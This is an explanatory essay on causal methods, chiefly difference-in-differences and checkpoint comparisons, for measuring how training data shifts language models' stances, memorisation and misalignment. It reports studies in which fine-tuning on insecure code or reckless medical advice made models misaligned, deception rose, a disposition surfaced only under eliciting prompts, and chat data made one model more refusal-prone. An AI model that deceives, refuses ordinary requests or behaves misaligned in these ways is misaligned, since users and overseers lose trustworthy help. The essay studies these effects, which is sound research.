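Researchers can change the training text without repeating a whole training run by restarting from a checkpoint. Biderman's team repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of Pythia's training, about 21 and 63 billion tokens, after changing most masculine pronouns to feminine ones. This reduced gender bias on a targeted test. The original run serves as the control because it continued from the same weights with the unedited text. The two edited runs are harder to compare with each other because the longer one both began earlier and included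 more edited text.

When a corpus is shuffled, the end of the first pass through it is a useful point for comparing checkpoints. Half of the Pythia models used a version of the corpus without near-duplicates, which holds about 207 billion tokens. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, so these models began a second pass after about 99,000 of their 143,000 updates. Checkpoints just before and after that point differ in whether the training text is new or repeated, while the objective and the kind of text stay the same. Biderman and colleagues found no sign that repetition lowered scores on standard tests.

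### Stage boundaries

The kind of data changes between training stages, so a value change at a stage boundary tells us more about the effect of content than one within a stage. But a boundary is a bundled treatment, because the objective and the settings usually change along with the data. In *Value Drifts*, for example, the move from SFT to DPO also cut the batch size from 128 examples to 32 and changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

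The learning rate schedule alone can create a misleading pattern. The SFT runs in that study used a brief warmup followed by cosine decay. If such a schedule ends at zero, the last tenth of the updates accounts for less than 0.2% of the learning rate summed over the run. A value may therefore look settled at the end of a stage only because the updates have become tiny. It can start changing again when the next stage raises the rate, even if the new data resembles the old.

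A control stage can separate these causes. Pretraining and midtraining have the same objective, so a developer could replace the midtraining text with ordinary pretraining text and keep the midtraining schedule. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 40% of the time before midtraining and 52% after it, but 47% after the control stage instead. Further training under the new schedule then accounts for 7 of the 12 points, and the selected text for the other 5. A control stage for DPO needs neutral preference pairs, because ordinary conversations don't fit the DPO objective.

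### Values during SFT and preference training

*Value Drifts* combines trajectories with controlled experiments. Mehar Bhatia and her colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They tested the checkpoints on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the position, opposed it or was neutral.

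Let vₜ(T)ₛ be the average probability of stance s on topic T at checkpoint t. The drift magnitude between checkpoints t and t′ is

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

and the drift time is

$$\eta_s(t,t') = \frac{n_{\text{ext}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where n_total is the number of updates in the stage. The other quantity, n_ext, is the number needed for the stance to come within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest value it reaches.

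Drift time depends on the precision of the test as well as on the model. In a hypothetical example, support peaks at 0.60 ± 0.08 in a stage of 6,000 updates. The trajectory first reaches 0.52, the lower end of that interval, after 1,500 updates, so the drift time is 0.25. Using four times as many questions would narrow the interval to about ± 0.04, raising its lower end to 0.56. If the trajectory first reaches 0.56 after 2,400 updates, the drift time becomes 0.40, even though the model changed in the same way.

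The largest early shift the study highlights came from training the 3B Llama model on WildChat. The probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The run lasted about 6,000 updates and the team saved a checkpoint every 500, so the shift was essentially complete by around the first checkpoint. By then the model had seen about 64,000 conversations, and the trajectory doesn't show which of them caused the shift.

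The evidence about content comes from a controlled experiment in which the team trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers. The neutral share rose by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. The data sets differed in the same direction, with 72% of the WildChat examples on the tested topics being neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% resembled refusals, which implies that about 45% of all the WildChat examples on these topics did. The new neutrality of the model trained on WildChat may therefore largely be a tendency to refuse.

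This experiment estimates the effect of replacing one whole data set with another. WildChat had about 256,000 training examples and Alpaca had 47,000, so the WildChat model also received more than five times as many updates. Isolating the effect of the opinions in the data would require equal numbers of examples and, ideally, the same questions with different answers.

The trajectories during preference training were flatter. The team used two common data sets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with three algorithms: DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO is a form of RL that penalises the model for moving far from its SFT version, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between answers. On abortion and immigration, training on UltraFeedback moved no stance by more than 0.18. The shifts on climate change were larger, with support rising by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, so "little change"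 describes most of the results but not all.

The team suspected that these data sets have a small value gap, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers usually take a similar stance. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics. They trained one set of models to prefer the supportive answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. This is the cleanest experiment in the study, because the prompts, answers and settings are identical and only the labels differ. The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive answer for the 3B Llama model, trained on WildChat and then with DPO:

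| Topic | Supportive answers preferred | Opposing answers preferred | Effect of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.84 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Climate change action | +0.44 | −0.40 | 0.84 |
| Immigration | +0.53 | −0.06 | 0.59 |
| Death penalty | +0.30 | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| Racism | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.25 |

Preference training can therefore change stances a lot. The figures in the third column are small partly because there was little room to fall. On abortion, opposition rose by 0.90, almost entirely by replacing neutral answers. The reversed effect for racism suggests a problem with the data or the measurement. The Qwen model may have failed to write answers in favour of racism, or the meaning of "supporting" the topic may have been unclear to the judge.

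The experiment gives less direct evidence for the value-gap explanation than for the effect of the labels. Because every synthetic pair concerned one of the tested topics, while UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs cover all sorts of requests, the larger shifts may come from the wider gap, the concentration on these topics, or both. A better comparison would mix the synthetic pairs into UltraFeedback in place of existing pairs on the same topics.

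Learning rate also confounds the comparison of algorithms, because it was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. The labels changed support for immigration by 0.59 under DPO, 0.21 under SimPO and 0.02 under PPO. The team attributes these differences to the algorithms' objectives, and weakening PPO's penalty did allow larger shifts. But the experiment compares the algorithms with their usual settings, so some of DPO's larger effect may come from its larger updates.

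### Skill before misalignment

The order in which two behaviours appear can suggest that they have separate causes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) looked for such an order in emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. A judge model scored 720 sentence completions from each model on a scale of 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The researchers counted a model as showing emergent misalignment if its insecure-code version scored significantly lower than its secure-code version.

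Only DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the 12 models, and Qwen3-235B met this test with both random seeds. Three more met it with one seed, and the other seven did not meet it in the runs available. The gap for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other. Because each insecure-code run has a secure-code counterpart, these gaps are experimental estimates, and the researchers could calculate them at every checkpoint, not just the last.

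In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. At the last checkpoint without a significant gap in alignment, they had on average completed 93% of their eventual change in coding behaviour. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, that checkpoint came after 8 of 40 updates, with 93% of the change complete. In one Qwen3-235B run, only 75% of the change was complete at that checkpoint.

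The method probably dates the misalignment too late. Schreiber and Goldstein called a checkpoint safe if the gap had a p-value of at least 0.05, which can also happen when the test is too weak to detect a real gap. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3, then with 720 completions per model the standard error of the gap is about 0.16, and a real gap of 0.2 points would usually go undetected. The search also ran backwards from the end of training and stopped at the first safe checkpoint. If the p-value stays close to 0.05, one chance result above it late in training can make the whole period before it look safe.

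Even if coding skill does appear before misalignment, both may come from a single process. For example, one underlying change could grow steadily from 0 to 100. If the coding test reaches its maximum when the change is at 30, and the alignment test registers nothing until 50, the trajectories will show skill first and misalignment later.

Results with other data are another reason for caution. When the researchers fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, and much sooner than with code. The last safe checkpoint came at step 4 or earlier, compared with steps 8 to 36 for code, and one model had no safe checkpoint. Medical advice is closer than code to the test's questions about harm and safety, so the order seems to depend on how directly the training data relates to the test.

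A trajectory measured with ordinary prompts can also miss a disposition that other prompts would reveal. The researchers gave early-stopped models instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour. Under several of these, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52–53% and well above the 21–27% of the model trained on secure code. Much of the change had apparently happened before the ordinary test detected any. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to its secure-code counterpart, so early stopping may have prevented the change in that model rather than hidden it.

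### More data or more updates

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task. Early stopping cannot show whether the extra data or the extra updates are responsible. Their runs made one pass through 5,400 examples in batches of 128, so every update also brought 128 new examples. A model stopped after 8 updates had seen 1,024 examples, while the full run took 43 updates and used all of them. Four runs would separate the two:

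| | 1,024 different examples | 5,400 different examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 updates | Stop early | Use batches of 675 |
| 43 updates | Repeat the examples about five times | Complete the full run |

Comparing along a row shows the effect of more varied data, and comparing down a column shows the effect of more updates. The separation is imperfect because larger batches also make each update less noisy.

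The researchers ran one test that kept the data the same and reduced the optimisation. OpenAI's fine-tuning service provides no intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they fine-tuned it again at 3% of the default learning rate. The alignment gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. The same examples did much less harm when each update was smaller, so the amount of data cannot fully explain the gap.

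Other evidence links misalignment to how closely the model fits its fine-tuning data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. Misalignment generally rose as the training loss (the model's prediction error on the fine-tuning data) fell. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at an equal or lower loss. This is compatible with the GPT-4o result if a model can do well on a test of the task before its loss stops falling.

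Together, these results suggest that optimisation matters, but they don't settle whether additional examples do too. Stopping early reduces both the amount of optimisation and the number of examples seen, so the distinction may not matter to a developer who only wants a safer model, but it does matter to someone deciding whether to collect fewer examples or train more gently on the ones they have.

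### Public checkpoint series

Three families of open models make most of this work possible for outsiders.

| Family | Pretraining checkpoints | Later stages | Link to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Step 0, ten more up to step 512, then every 1,000 steps | None | Tools rebuild the exact batch at each step |
| OLMo 2 | Sparse at first in the main 1B run; an extra run has one every 1,000 steps up to 36,000 | Midtraining, SFT, DPO, RL | Midtraining runs with different data orders |
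| Olmo 3 | Step 0, then from step 1,000 | Midtraining, long documents, SFT, DPO, RL | Training text for each base stage, plus the post-training data |

Pythia's checkpoints provide the best record of the earliest training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that Pythia's models began to learn word forms before they had been trained on 100 million tokens. The 7B Olmo 3 model had been trained on about 4 billion tokens by step 1,000, so its public checkpoints miss that phase. However, Pythia's models had no post-training, so they are a poor choice for studying refusals or an assistant's stated values.

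OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are better suited to those questions because their checkpoints continue into post-training. The Allen Institute for AI's model card *Olmo 3 1025 7B* explains how to load checkpoints from each of the three base stages, so a researcher can continue training from any of them with different data. OLMo 2's midtraining runs also allow a direct test of the effect of data order. If runs on the same text in different orders end with the same values, the order probably mattered little.

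A newer release, *SwaFlow* (2026), includes a tool that lists the source documents behind any training step without rebuilding the data set. The release covers flow models, which generate text differently from the models discussed here. In a check on 170 sequences from eight points in training, the listed documents exactly matched what the model had been trained on. The same kind of record for an assistant's post-training would let researchers compare the examples used before and after a change in values.

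Public checkpoint series contain errors that can look like sudden changes in behaviour. Yahia and colleagues excluded three early checkpoints of the 13B OLMo 2 model because, unlike the checkpoints around them, they performed like an untrained model. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports a defect in the checkpoints of the 1B Pythia model, whose public training record also combines three runs separated by restarts. Testing general language ability at each checkpoint will catch the worst of these errors.

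Some checkpoints also have more than one predecessor. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32B Olmo 3 model through midtraining in two parallel runs and then merged the weights, and the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models are also merges of several runs. If a value changes between the last checkpoint of one run and the merged model, merging alone may have caused the change. Testing the final checkpoint of every run before the merge would show whether the runs already differed on that value.

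## Comparing trained and untrained material over time

Between two checkpoints, a model trains on the material a researcher is studying and on much other material. Difference-in-differences uses topics or texts that were absent from the training data in that interval to estimate how much the model would have changed without the studied material.

In an invented example, a training stage contains essays in favour of some policies, such as a wealth tax and a ban on whaling, and nothing about others. Over the stage, the model's agreement with the treated policies rises from 40% to 62%, and its agreement with the untreated policies rises from 45% to 55%.

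### Filling in the missing outcome

Let Y₀ and Y₁ be agreement before and after the stage, and write the potential outcomes as Y(1) with the essays and Y(0) without them. D is 1 for treated topics and 0 for untreated topics. The estimand is the average effect on the treated topics:

$$\tau = E[Y_1(1) \mid D=1] - E[Y_1(0) \mid D=1]$$

The first term is 62%, and the second is the missing counterfactual. Using the treated topics' own earlier score, 40%, as the counterfactual gives an effect of 22 points. This estimate is correct only if agreement would otherwise have stayed the same, and the untreated topics suggest it would have risen. Using the untreated topics' later score, 55%, gives 7 points, but this assumes that both sets of topics would otherwise have ended with the same score, even though they started with different ones.

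Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends instead. Without the essays, agreement on the treated topics would have changed by the same amount, on average, as agreement on the untreated topics:

$$E[Y_1(0) - Y_0(0) \mid D=1] = E[Y_1(0) - Y_0(0) \mid D=0]$$

The right-hand side is observable, and in the example it is 10 points. Moving one term across gives

$$E[Y_1(0) \mid D=1] = E[Y_0(0) \mid D=1] + 10$$

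One unknown remains, which is what agreement on the treated topics would have been before the stage if no essays had been coming. The no-anticipation assumption sets it equal to the 40% that the researcher measured, because the essays could not affect the model before it trained on them. The counterfactual is therefore 50%, and the estimated effect is 62 − 50 = 12 points. Written as a calculation on averages, the estimator is the change in the treated topics minus the change in the untreated ones:

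$$\hat\tau = (62 - 40) - (55 - 45) = 12$$

These 12 points are a causal effect only if agreement on the treated topics would have risen by 10 points without the essays. The essays must also not have affected the first measurement or agreement on the untreated topics (interference). The two sets of topics can start at different levels, and the developer need not have chosen the treated topics at random, but the reason for choosing them must not also have made agreement on them rise faster. Even if these conditions hold, the estimate applies only to the treated topics, and the same essays might have a larger or smaller effect on the others.

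People sometimes respond to a policy before it starts, so Chen, Sant'Anna and Xie (2025), in *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators*, suggest dating such a treatment from its announcement. A model cannot respond to text it has not yet processed, but a study of training can still use the wrong start date if similar material appeared earlier. Olmo 3's midtraining text, for instance, already included some instructions, so a study of instruction data cannot treat the checkpoint just before SFT as untreated. In the invented example, suppose similar essays in an earlier stage had already raised agreement on the treated topics from 34% to 40%. The essays from both stages would then have a combined effect of 18 points, but the calculation would include only the 12 points added in the later stage.

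### Memorisation in Pythia

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to language models. It defines memorisation as the causal effect that training on a sequence has on the model's ability to predict it. Some earlier researchers had estimated this effect by training many models with and without a given text, which is expensive and gives an average over training runs rather than the effect for a particular model. Others had counted the strings a model could recite, which assumes that the model could not have recited them without training on them. That assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage, but a model may complete a short, predictable one without having trained on it.

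Each training sequence has a treatment step g, the step at which the model trained on it. Held-out validation sequences have g = ∞. For sequences from step g, the expected memorisation at checkpoint c is

$$\tau_{g,c} = E[Y_c(g) - Y_c(\infty) \mid G = g]$$

where Y is the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence and G is the sequence's actual treatment step. The estimator has the same form as in the policy example, with the last checkpoint before training as the baseline:

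$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \left(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\right)$$

The team applied it to eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, using the versions trained on text without near-duplicates. They grouped the training text into blocks of 1,000 batches to match the spacing of Pythia's checkpoints, and treated each block as if the model had trained on it all at once. They drew ten batches from each block and ten sequences from each batch, which gave 14,300 training sequences, and then added 2,000 validation sequences. They scored the sequences at 96 time points, from step 0 to step 95,000, near the end of the first pass through the data.

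The results form a matrix, with a row for each block's treatment step and a column for each checkpoint. Entries before treatment are zero by assumption. The diagonal shows memorization of a block right after the model trains on it, each row follows one block as training continues, and the last column shows how much memorization remains at the end of the pass. If the team had tested each of the 4,560 entries at or after treatment separately at the 5% level, about 228 would have looked significant by chance, so they used confidence intervals designed to hold for the whole matrix at once.

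Larger models memorised more and kept it for longer, and the smallest model kept nothing measurable. On the diagonal, memorisation was stronger early in training and roughly followed the learning rate. Memorisation of a block then faded, levelling off about 25,000 steps after treatment. By the end of the pass, many blocks no longer had a significant effect, and the most recent blocks had the largest effects. The team suggests that a high learning rate makes a model memorise new text strongly but also forget old text, while the low rate near the end causes little forgetting of recent text. The pattern was similar enough across sizes that the 410-million-weight model's matrix predicted the 12-billion-weight model's well.

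The diagonal probably understates the immediate effect, because the model sees sequences near the start of a block almost 1,000 steps before the next checkpoint, and forgetting starts quickly. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) tracked individual batches in a small OLMo 2 model and found that their likelihood spiked right after training, then fell back much of the way.

Biderman and colleagues found no difference in memorisation between text seen early and late in Pythia's training. Lesci's team attributes the disagreement with its own result to different measures and statistics. *Hubble* (2025) supports the recency result with an experiment that trained several 1B models on 100 billion tokens and inserted a set of test texts in different parts of training. The final model did not retain the texts when they appeared only in the first quarter, and it retained more when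 they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

### Why random order helps

Shuffling randomly decides which sequences fall into a given block. If the validation text comes from the same source, the block and the validation set should differ on average only in whether the model trained on them. If the model hadn't trained on the block, it would have improved at predicting both by about the same amount, which is the parallel trends assumption.

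If sequences were assigned at random to the training and validation sets, a researcher could compare the two sets at one checkpoint, without an earlier measurement. Lesci and colleagues prefer difference-in-differences for two reasons. It still works when there is a constant gap between the two sets, which can arise when developers remove duplicates from the training text but not from the validation text. It is also usually more precise, because some sequences are much harder to predict than others, and subtracting each sequence's earlier score removes most of that variation.

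Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 100 across sequences, and we compare 100 sequences from a block with 2,000 from the validation set. The simple comparison has a standard error of about 10.2. If a sequence's scores at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.95, the difference-in-differences estimate has a standard error of about 3.2. An effect of 8 would be hard to distinguish from noise with the simple comparison but fairly clear with difference-in-differences.

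Random assignment of training sequences does not justify assuming parallel trends in studies of values, because developers don't choose topics at random. If a developer includes essays about a wealth tax but leaves out essays about road tolls, a researcher comparing the two topics needs a separate argument that the model's views on both would have changed by the same amount without those essays.

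### Topics that enter training at different times

The usual way to analyse units with different start dates is a two-way fixed effects regression:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here αᵢ is a constant for topic i, λₜ is a change that all topics share at checkpoint t, and D is 1 once the topic has entered training. The coefficient β is meant to estimate the effect of training. It equals the difference-in-differences estimate when there are two groups and one start date, but with several start dates it can have the wrong sign, because the regression also uses topics that have already entered training as controls.

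In this invented example, the entries are percentages of agreement, and topics that have not entered training rise by 3 points between checkpoints:

| Topics | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (enter after checkpoint 1) | 40 | 47 | 62 |
| Late (enter after checkpoint 2) | 50 | 53 | 60 |
| Never enter | 45 | 48 | 51 |

Without training, the early topics would have reached 43 and then 46, so the true effect of training on them is 4 points and then 16 points. The late topics would have reached 56, so the effect on them is 4 points.

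In a study with only the early and late topics, in equal numbers, the early topics gain 7 points between checkpoints 1 and 2 and the late topics gain 3, which gives the correct effect of 4. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the late topics enter training and gain 7 points, while the early topics, now serving as controls, gain 15, so the estimated effect is −8. The early topics gain this much because the effect of training on them is still growing, and the regression subtracts that growth from the late topics' gain. The regression's β is the average of 4 and −8, which is −2, although every true effect is positive and their average is 8.

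Adding an equal number of topics that never enter training raises β to 4. The sign is now right, but the size is half the true average because the regression happens to give the 16-point effect no weight. If the effect on the early topics had stayed at 4, they would have gained only 3 points in the second interval, and using them as controls would not have biased the comparison. The bias comes from effects that change over time or differ between groups.

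Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid it by estimating a separate effect for each group at each date. A group consists of all the units first treated at date g:

$$ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid G=g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{never treated}]$$

They derive this formula by working backwards. A group's untreated outcome at date t is its untreated outcome one date earlier plus the change in the never-treated group. This step repeats back to g − 1, when the group was actually untreated, so its outcome is known. In the table, the early topics' effect at checkpoint 3 is (62 − 40) − (51 − 45) = 16. The other two effects are each 4, and the researcher can then average all three with explicit, equal weights to get 8.

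Topics that have not yet entered training can also serve as controls until they do. This adds data, but it requires parallel trends to hold for those topics as well. These controls also run out: in a study with only early and late topics, no untreated topics remain at checkpoint 3, so the 16-point effect cannot be estimated. Lesci et al. had validation sequences to compare with every block, so they never had to use text from the training set as a control.

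How much this matters in practice depends on the field. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. Switching to an estimator of the Callaway and Sant'Anna type changed the sign in 14.9% of comparisons, but only 3.9% had both a sign change and a significant difference between the estimates. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, repeated the exercise with 355 results from business journals and found sign changes in 25.1% of comparisons. The estimators disagreed most in a few papers, in data where units enter and leave, and in designs where every unit is eventually treated.

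Researchers studying training data have good reason to expect effects to vary. In Pythia, the effect of training on a text depended on when it happened and how long ago it was, so a regression with a single β would have described the model badly. Estimating a separate effect for each group at each date reduces precision somewhat, since Hull found standard errors 40% larger on average. A researcher who still prefers the regression can check how much it relies on units already treated. *An Anatomy of Event Studies* (Shen, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact weight that such an estimate gives to each unit at each date.

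### Studies that come close for values

No published study appears to have applied staggered difference-in-differences to a model's values, though several include some parts of the design.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this comparison. The researchers measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models, before and after fine-tuning on each of 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment. Each fine-tuned model had a control, in nearly every case trained on the same prompts with good answers. They expressed each change as a share of how much worse the behaviour could have become. Deception rose by 0.429 after training on the bad answers and fell by 0.114 after training on the good ones, a difference of 0.543. A before-and-after comparison of only the models trained on bad answers would have left out about a fifth of that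 difference.

The calculation has the form of difference-in-differences, but the "before" scores don't affect the result, because both versions start as the same model and their starting scores cancel out. The study therefore compares two finished models, which makes it a controlled experiment with one start date. It needs no parallel trends assumption, but the team had to train every model twice.

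*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) is closer to a quasi-experiment. It correlates the stances of training documents on a set of policy issues with the stances of models at successive training stages. On law and order, the documents lean only weakly in every data set except one used for preference training. A researcher could therefore treat law and order as the issue that changes at that stage and compare it with issues on which the data kept the same lean. But one treated issue is too few, because anything else unusual about law and order would look like an effect of the data.

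*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* reports how often later interventions flip a model's preference, with separate results for questions on material that training covered and questions on material it did not. These two sets of questions could serve as treated and untreated groups if a study followed both from before training.

### A design for values

A study could create its own variation in training data by continuing to train an open model from a public checkpoint. Suppose it uses 48 policy topics in 24 pairs. The topics in a pair should match in the model's starting level of agreement, how much the corpus already contains about them, and how agreement changed over earlier checkpoints. One topic in each pair receives essays arguing for the policy, starting at step 10,000 for eight topics, 20,000 for another eight and 30,000 for the last eight. Its partner receives the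 same number of neutral articles at the same step, so that the comparison captures the effect of the essays' stance and not just of extra attention to the topic. The new documents replace ordinary text, which keeps the total amount of training the same.

The researcher asks the same 25 questions about every topic every 2,000 steps, starting well before step 10,000, and estimates an effect for each group of eight at each checkpoint. If the change in a topic's average agreement has a standard deviation of 8 points, comparing eight treated topics with their eight partners gives a standard error of 4 points. Pooling all 24 pairs reduces it to about 2.3. An effect of 12 points would therefore be detectable in a single group, but an effect of 5 points would be detectable only in the pooled data. With so few topics, several checkpoints from before treatment make a better baseline than the last one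 alone. Chen and colleagues show how to weight them, and found in a reanalysis of medical spending data that other estimators would often need samples at least 30% larger to match the precision of theirs. This gain depends on trends having been parallel before treatment as well as after it, and the theory behind it assumes many more units than the 48 topics here.

Bordt and Pawelczyk's work suggests that a design like this is practical. They ran ten unrelated experiments within one training run of an OLMo 2 model with about 1.5 billion weights, altering 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens. The model's overall performance barely changed, and the experiments had negligible effects on one another. They also released software for running such experiments from OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 checkpoints.

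In one of their ten experiments, an algorithm tested every 1,000 steps how well the model knew certain invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared in later text. This was a good way to find out how much exposure the model needs, but a difference-in-differences study should avoid it. In a study of values, topics on which agreement was already lagging would receive more essays, so the treatment would depend on the trend that must be parallel for the comparison to be valid. Researchers should fix the dates and amounts of the essays before training starts.

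The essays could appear in one burst or continue to the end of training, and these are different treatments. Given what happened to the early texts in *Hubble*, a burst at step 10,000 might change the model's answers for a while but have no effect on the finished model. The estimates at the last checkpoint are the ones that matter to users, while the earlier estimates show whether an effect missing at the end never appeared or appeared and then faded. A falling learning rate would also make later groups look less responsive. Holding the rate constant from step 10,000 onwards would avoid this.

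*Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents about particular facts to pretraining text generally helped models learn those facts but did not guarantee it. So if agreement doesn't change, the researcher should test whether the model can at least reproduce the essays' arguments. If it cannot, the essays were too few or too weak to test the idea.

Training on the essays could also affect the model's responses on the partner topics. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained a finished 14B chat model on synthetic documents describing invented behaviours. The probability the model gave to the fictional Tyrell Corporation being real rose from 3% to 53%.

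If the researcher randomly chooses which topic in each pair gets the essays, the study is a randomised experiment, and subtracting the earlier scores mainly improves its precision. Olmo 3 would allow a simple quasi-experimental version with no new training. A researcher could label the topics in its DPO data, find comparable topics missing from that data, and question the checkpoints from before and after DPO about both sets. Because the developers did not choose the DPO topics at random, the result would depend almost entirely on the assumption of parallel trends.

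## Testing whether parallel trends hold

The 12-point estimate for the essays depends on the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe how agreement on the treated topics would have changed without the essays, so no test can confirm the assumption. Researchers can check for ways that training often violates it, and calculate how large a violation would overturn the result.

### The choice of scale

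The sign of a difference-in-differences estimate can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose agreement rises from 10% to 20% on treated topics and from 50% to 62% on untreated ones. The treated topics gained 10 percentage points and the untreated ones 12, so the estimate is −2 points. Many statisticians would use log-odds instead, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate of agreement. On that scale the treated topics gained 0.81 and the untreated ones 0.49, so the estimate is +0.32.

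The counterfactual depends on the scale. Without the training, the treated topics would have reached 22% if trends are parallel in percentages, but only 15.3% if they are parallel in log-odds, because the same change in log-odds moves a rate less when it starts near zero. The actual figure was 20%, so the estimated effect of the training is negative on the percentage scale and positive on the log-odds scale.

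Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) showed in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that trends are parallel on every scale that keeps outcomes in the same order only if the whole distribution of untreated outcomes shifts in parallel, not just its average. This requires that treatment was as good as random, that neither group's distribution of untreated outcomes would have changed over time, or that the population is a mixture of these two cases. Topics chosen by a developer will rarely meet any of these conditions. With yes-or-no answers, relabelling "no" and "yes" with other numbers cannot break parallel trends, but switching to log-odds can, because log-odds transform a topic's rate of agreement rather than the individual answers.

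The data can sometimes show that whether parallel trends hold must depend on the scale. Suppose 10% of treated topics start with agreement below 20%, while the share of untreated topics in that band falls from 30% to 5%. If the distributions moved in parallel, the treated share would also have fallen by 25 points, to −15%, which is impossible. Roth and Sant'Anna found negative implied shares in American wage data for 2007 to 2015, but not for 2010 to 2015. The scale may still matter even when no implied share is negative.

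A researcher should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results and explain the choice. Log-odds make sense if the stage mainly makes the model more agreeable in general. A language model computes a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores to probabilities, so adding a constant to the score for "agree" relative to "disagree" shifts the log-odds equally at every starting level. The researcher can still report the effect in percentage points. If agreement is 20% and would otherwise have been 15.3%, the effect is 4.7 points. Comparing topics that start at similar levels is better still, because the choice of scale then matters less. In the essay example, where the two groups start at 40% and 45%, using log-odds changes the estimate only from 12 to 12.1 points.

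### Topics that change at different speeds

A topic on which the model already agrees 96% of the time can rise by at most 4 points, which makes it a poor control for one at 40%. Using log-odds reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because topics can also differ in when the model learns about them. Two topics may move together for most of training and then separate because the model has acquired an ability that matters for only one of them. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, repeats an example from economics. The average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge, but it would be wrong to conclude that bar mitzvahs, which boys have at 13, cause the difference.

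A low learning rate can hide such differences. Suppose that at the full rate, and without any essays, the treated topics would gain 6 points every 1,000 steps and the untreated ones 2. By the end of a stage, when the rate has fallen to 2% of its peak, they gain only about 0.12 and 0.04 points per 1,000 steps, so both groups look flat. When the next stage restores the full rate, the groups move apart by 4 points every 1,000 steps. Flat lines at the end of a stage are therefore almost no evidence that trends will be parallel in the next one.

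Plotting each topic separately, with the learning rate on the same chart, usually reveals these patterns, which group averages can hide. The researcher can then drop topics close to 0% or 100% and match the rest on level and slope at checkpoints where the learning rate was similar to its value during treatment.

Taking controls from the same family of topics also helps. Marcus and Sant'Anna (2020), in *The role of parallel trends in event study settings*, re-examined a finding that after American states took over enforcement of the Clean Water Act, violations fell more in states with a history of corruption. The finding held when they used all states as controls but essentially disappeared when they let corrupt states have their own trend. The result of a study of essays about taxation could likewise depend on whether its controls are other economic policies or policies of every kind.

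If no single control group is convincing, two may be enough to bound the effect. Suppose one set of untreated topics has always changed faster than the treated topics and now gains 13 points, while another has always changed more slowly and gains 6. If the treated topics would have gained between 6 and 13 points without the essays, and they actually gained 22, the effect of the essays is between 22 − 13 = 9 and 22 − 6 = 16 points.

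### Data added where a model behaves badly

Developers often add data on topics where a model has just done badly, and those scores tend to recover anyway. For example, a model might comply with 20% of harmful requests on every topic. If its developer tests 25 requests per topic, the measured rates will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The developer then adds safety examples for the worst quarter of topics, which average about 30.2% on this test, against 16.6% for the rest. If the examples have no effect, both groups will average 20% on the next test, a fall of 10.2 points for the treated topics and a rise of 3.4 points for the others. A difference-in-differences estimate would then wrongly attribute a 13.6-point reduction to the examples.

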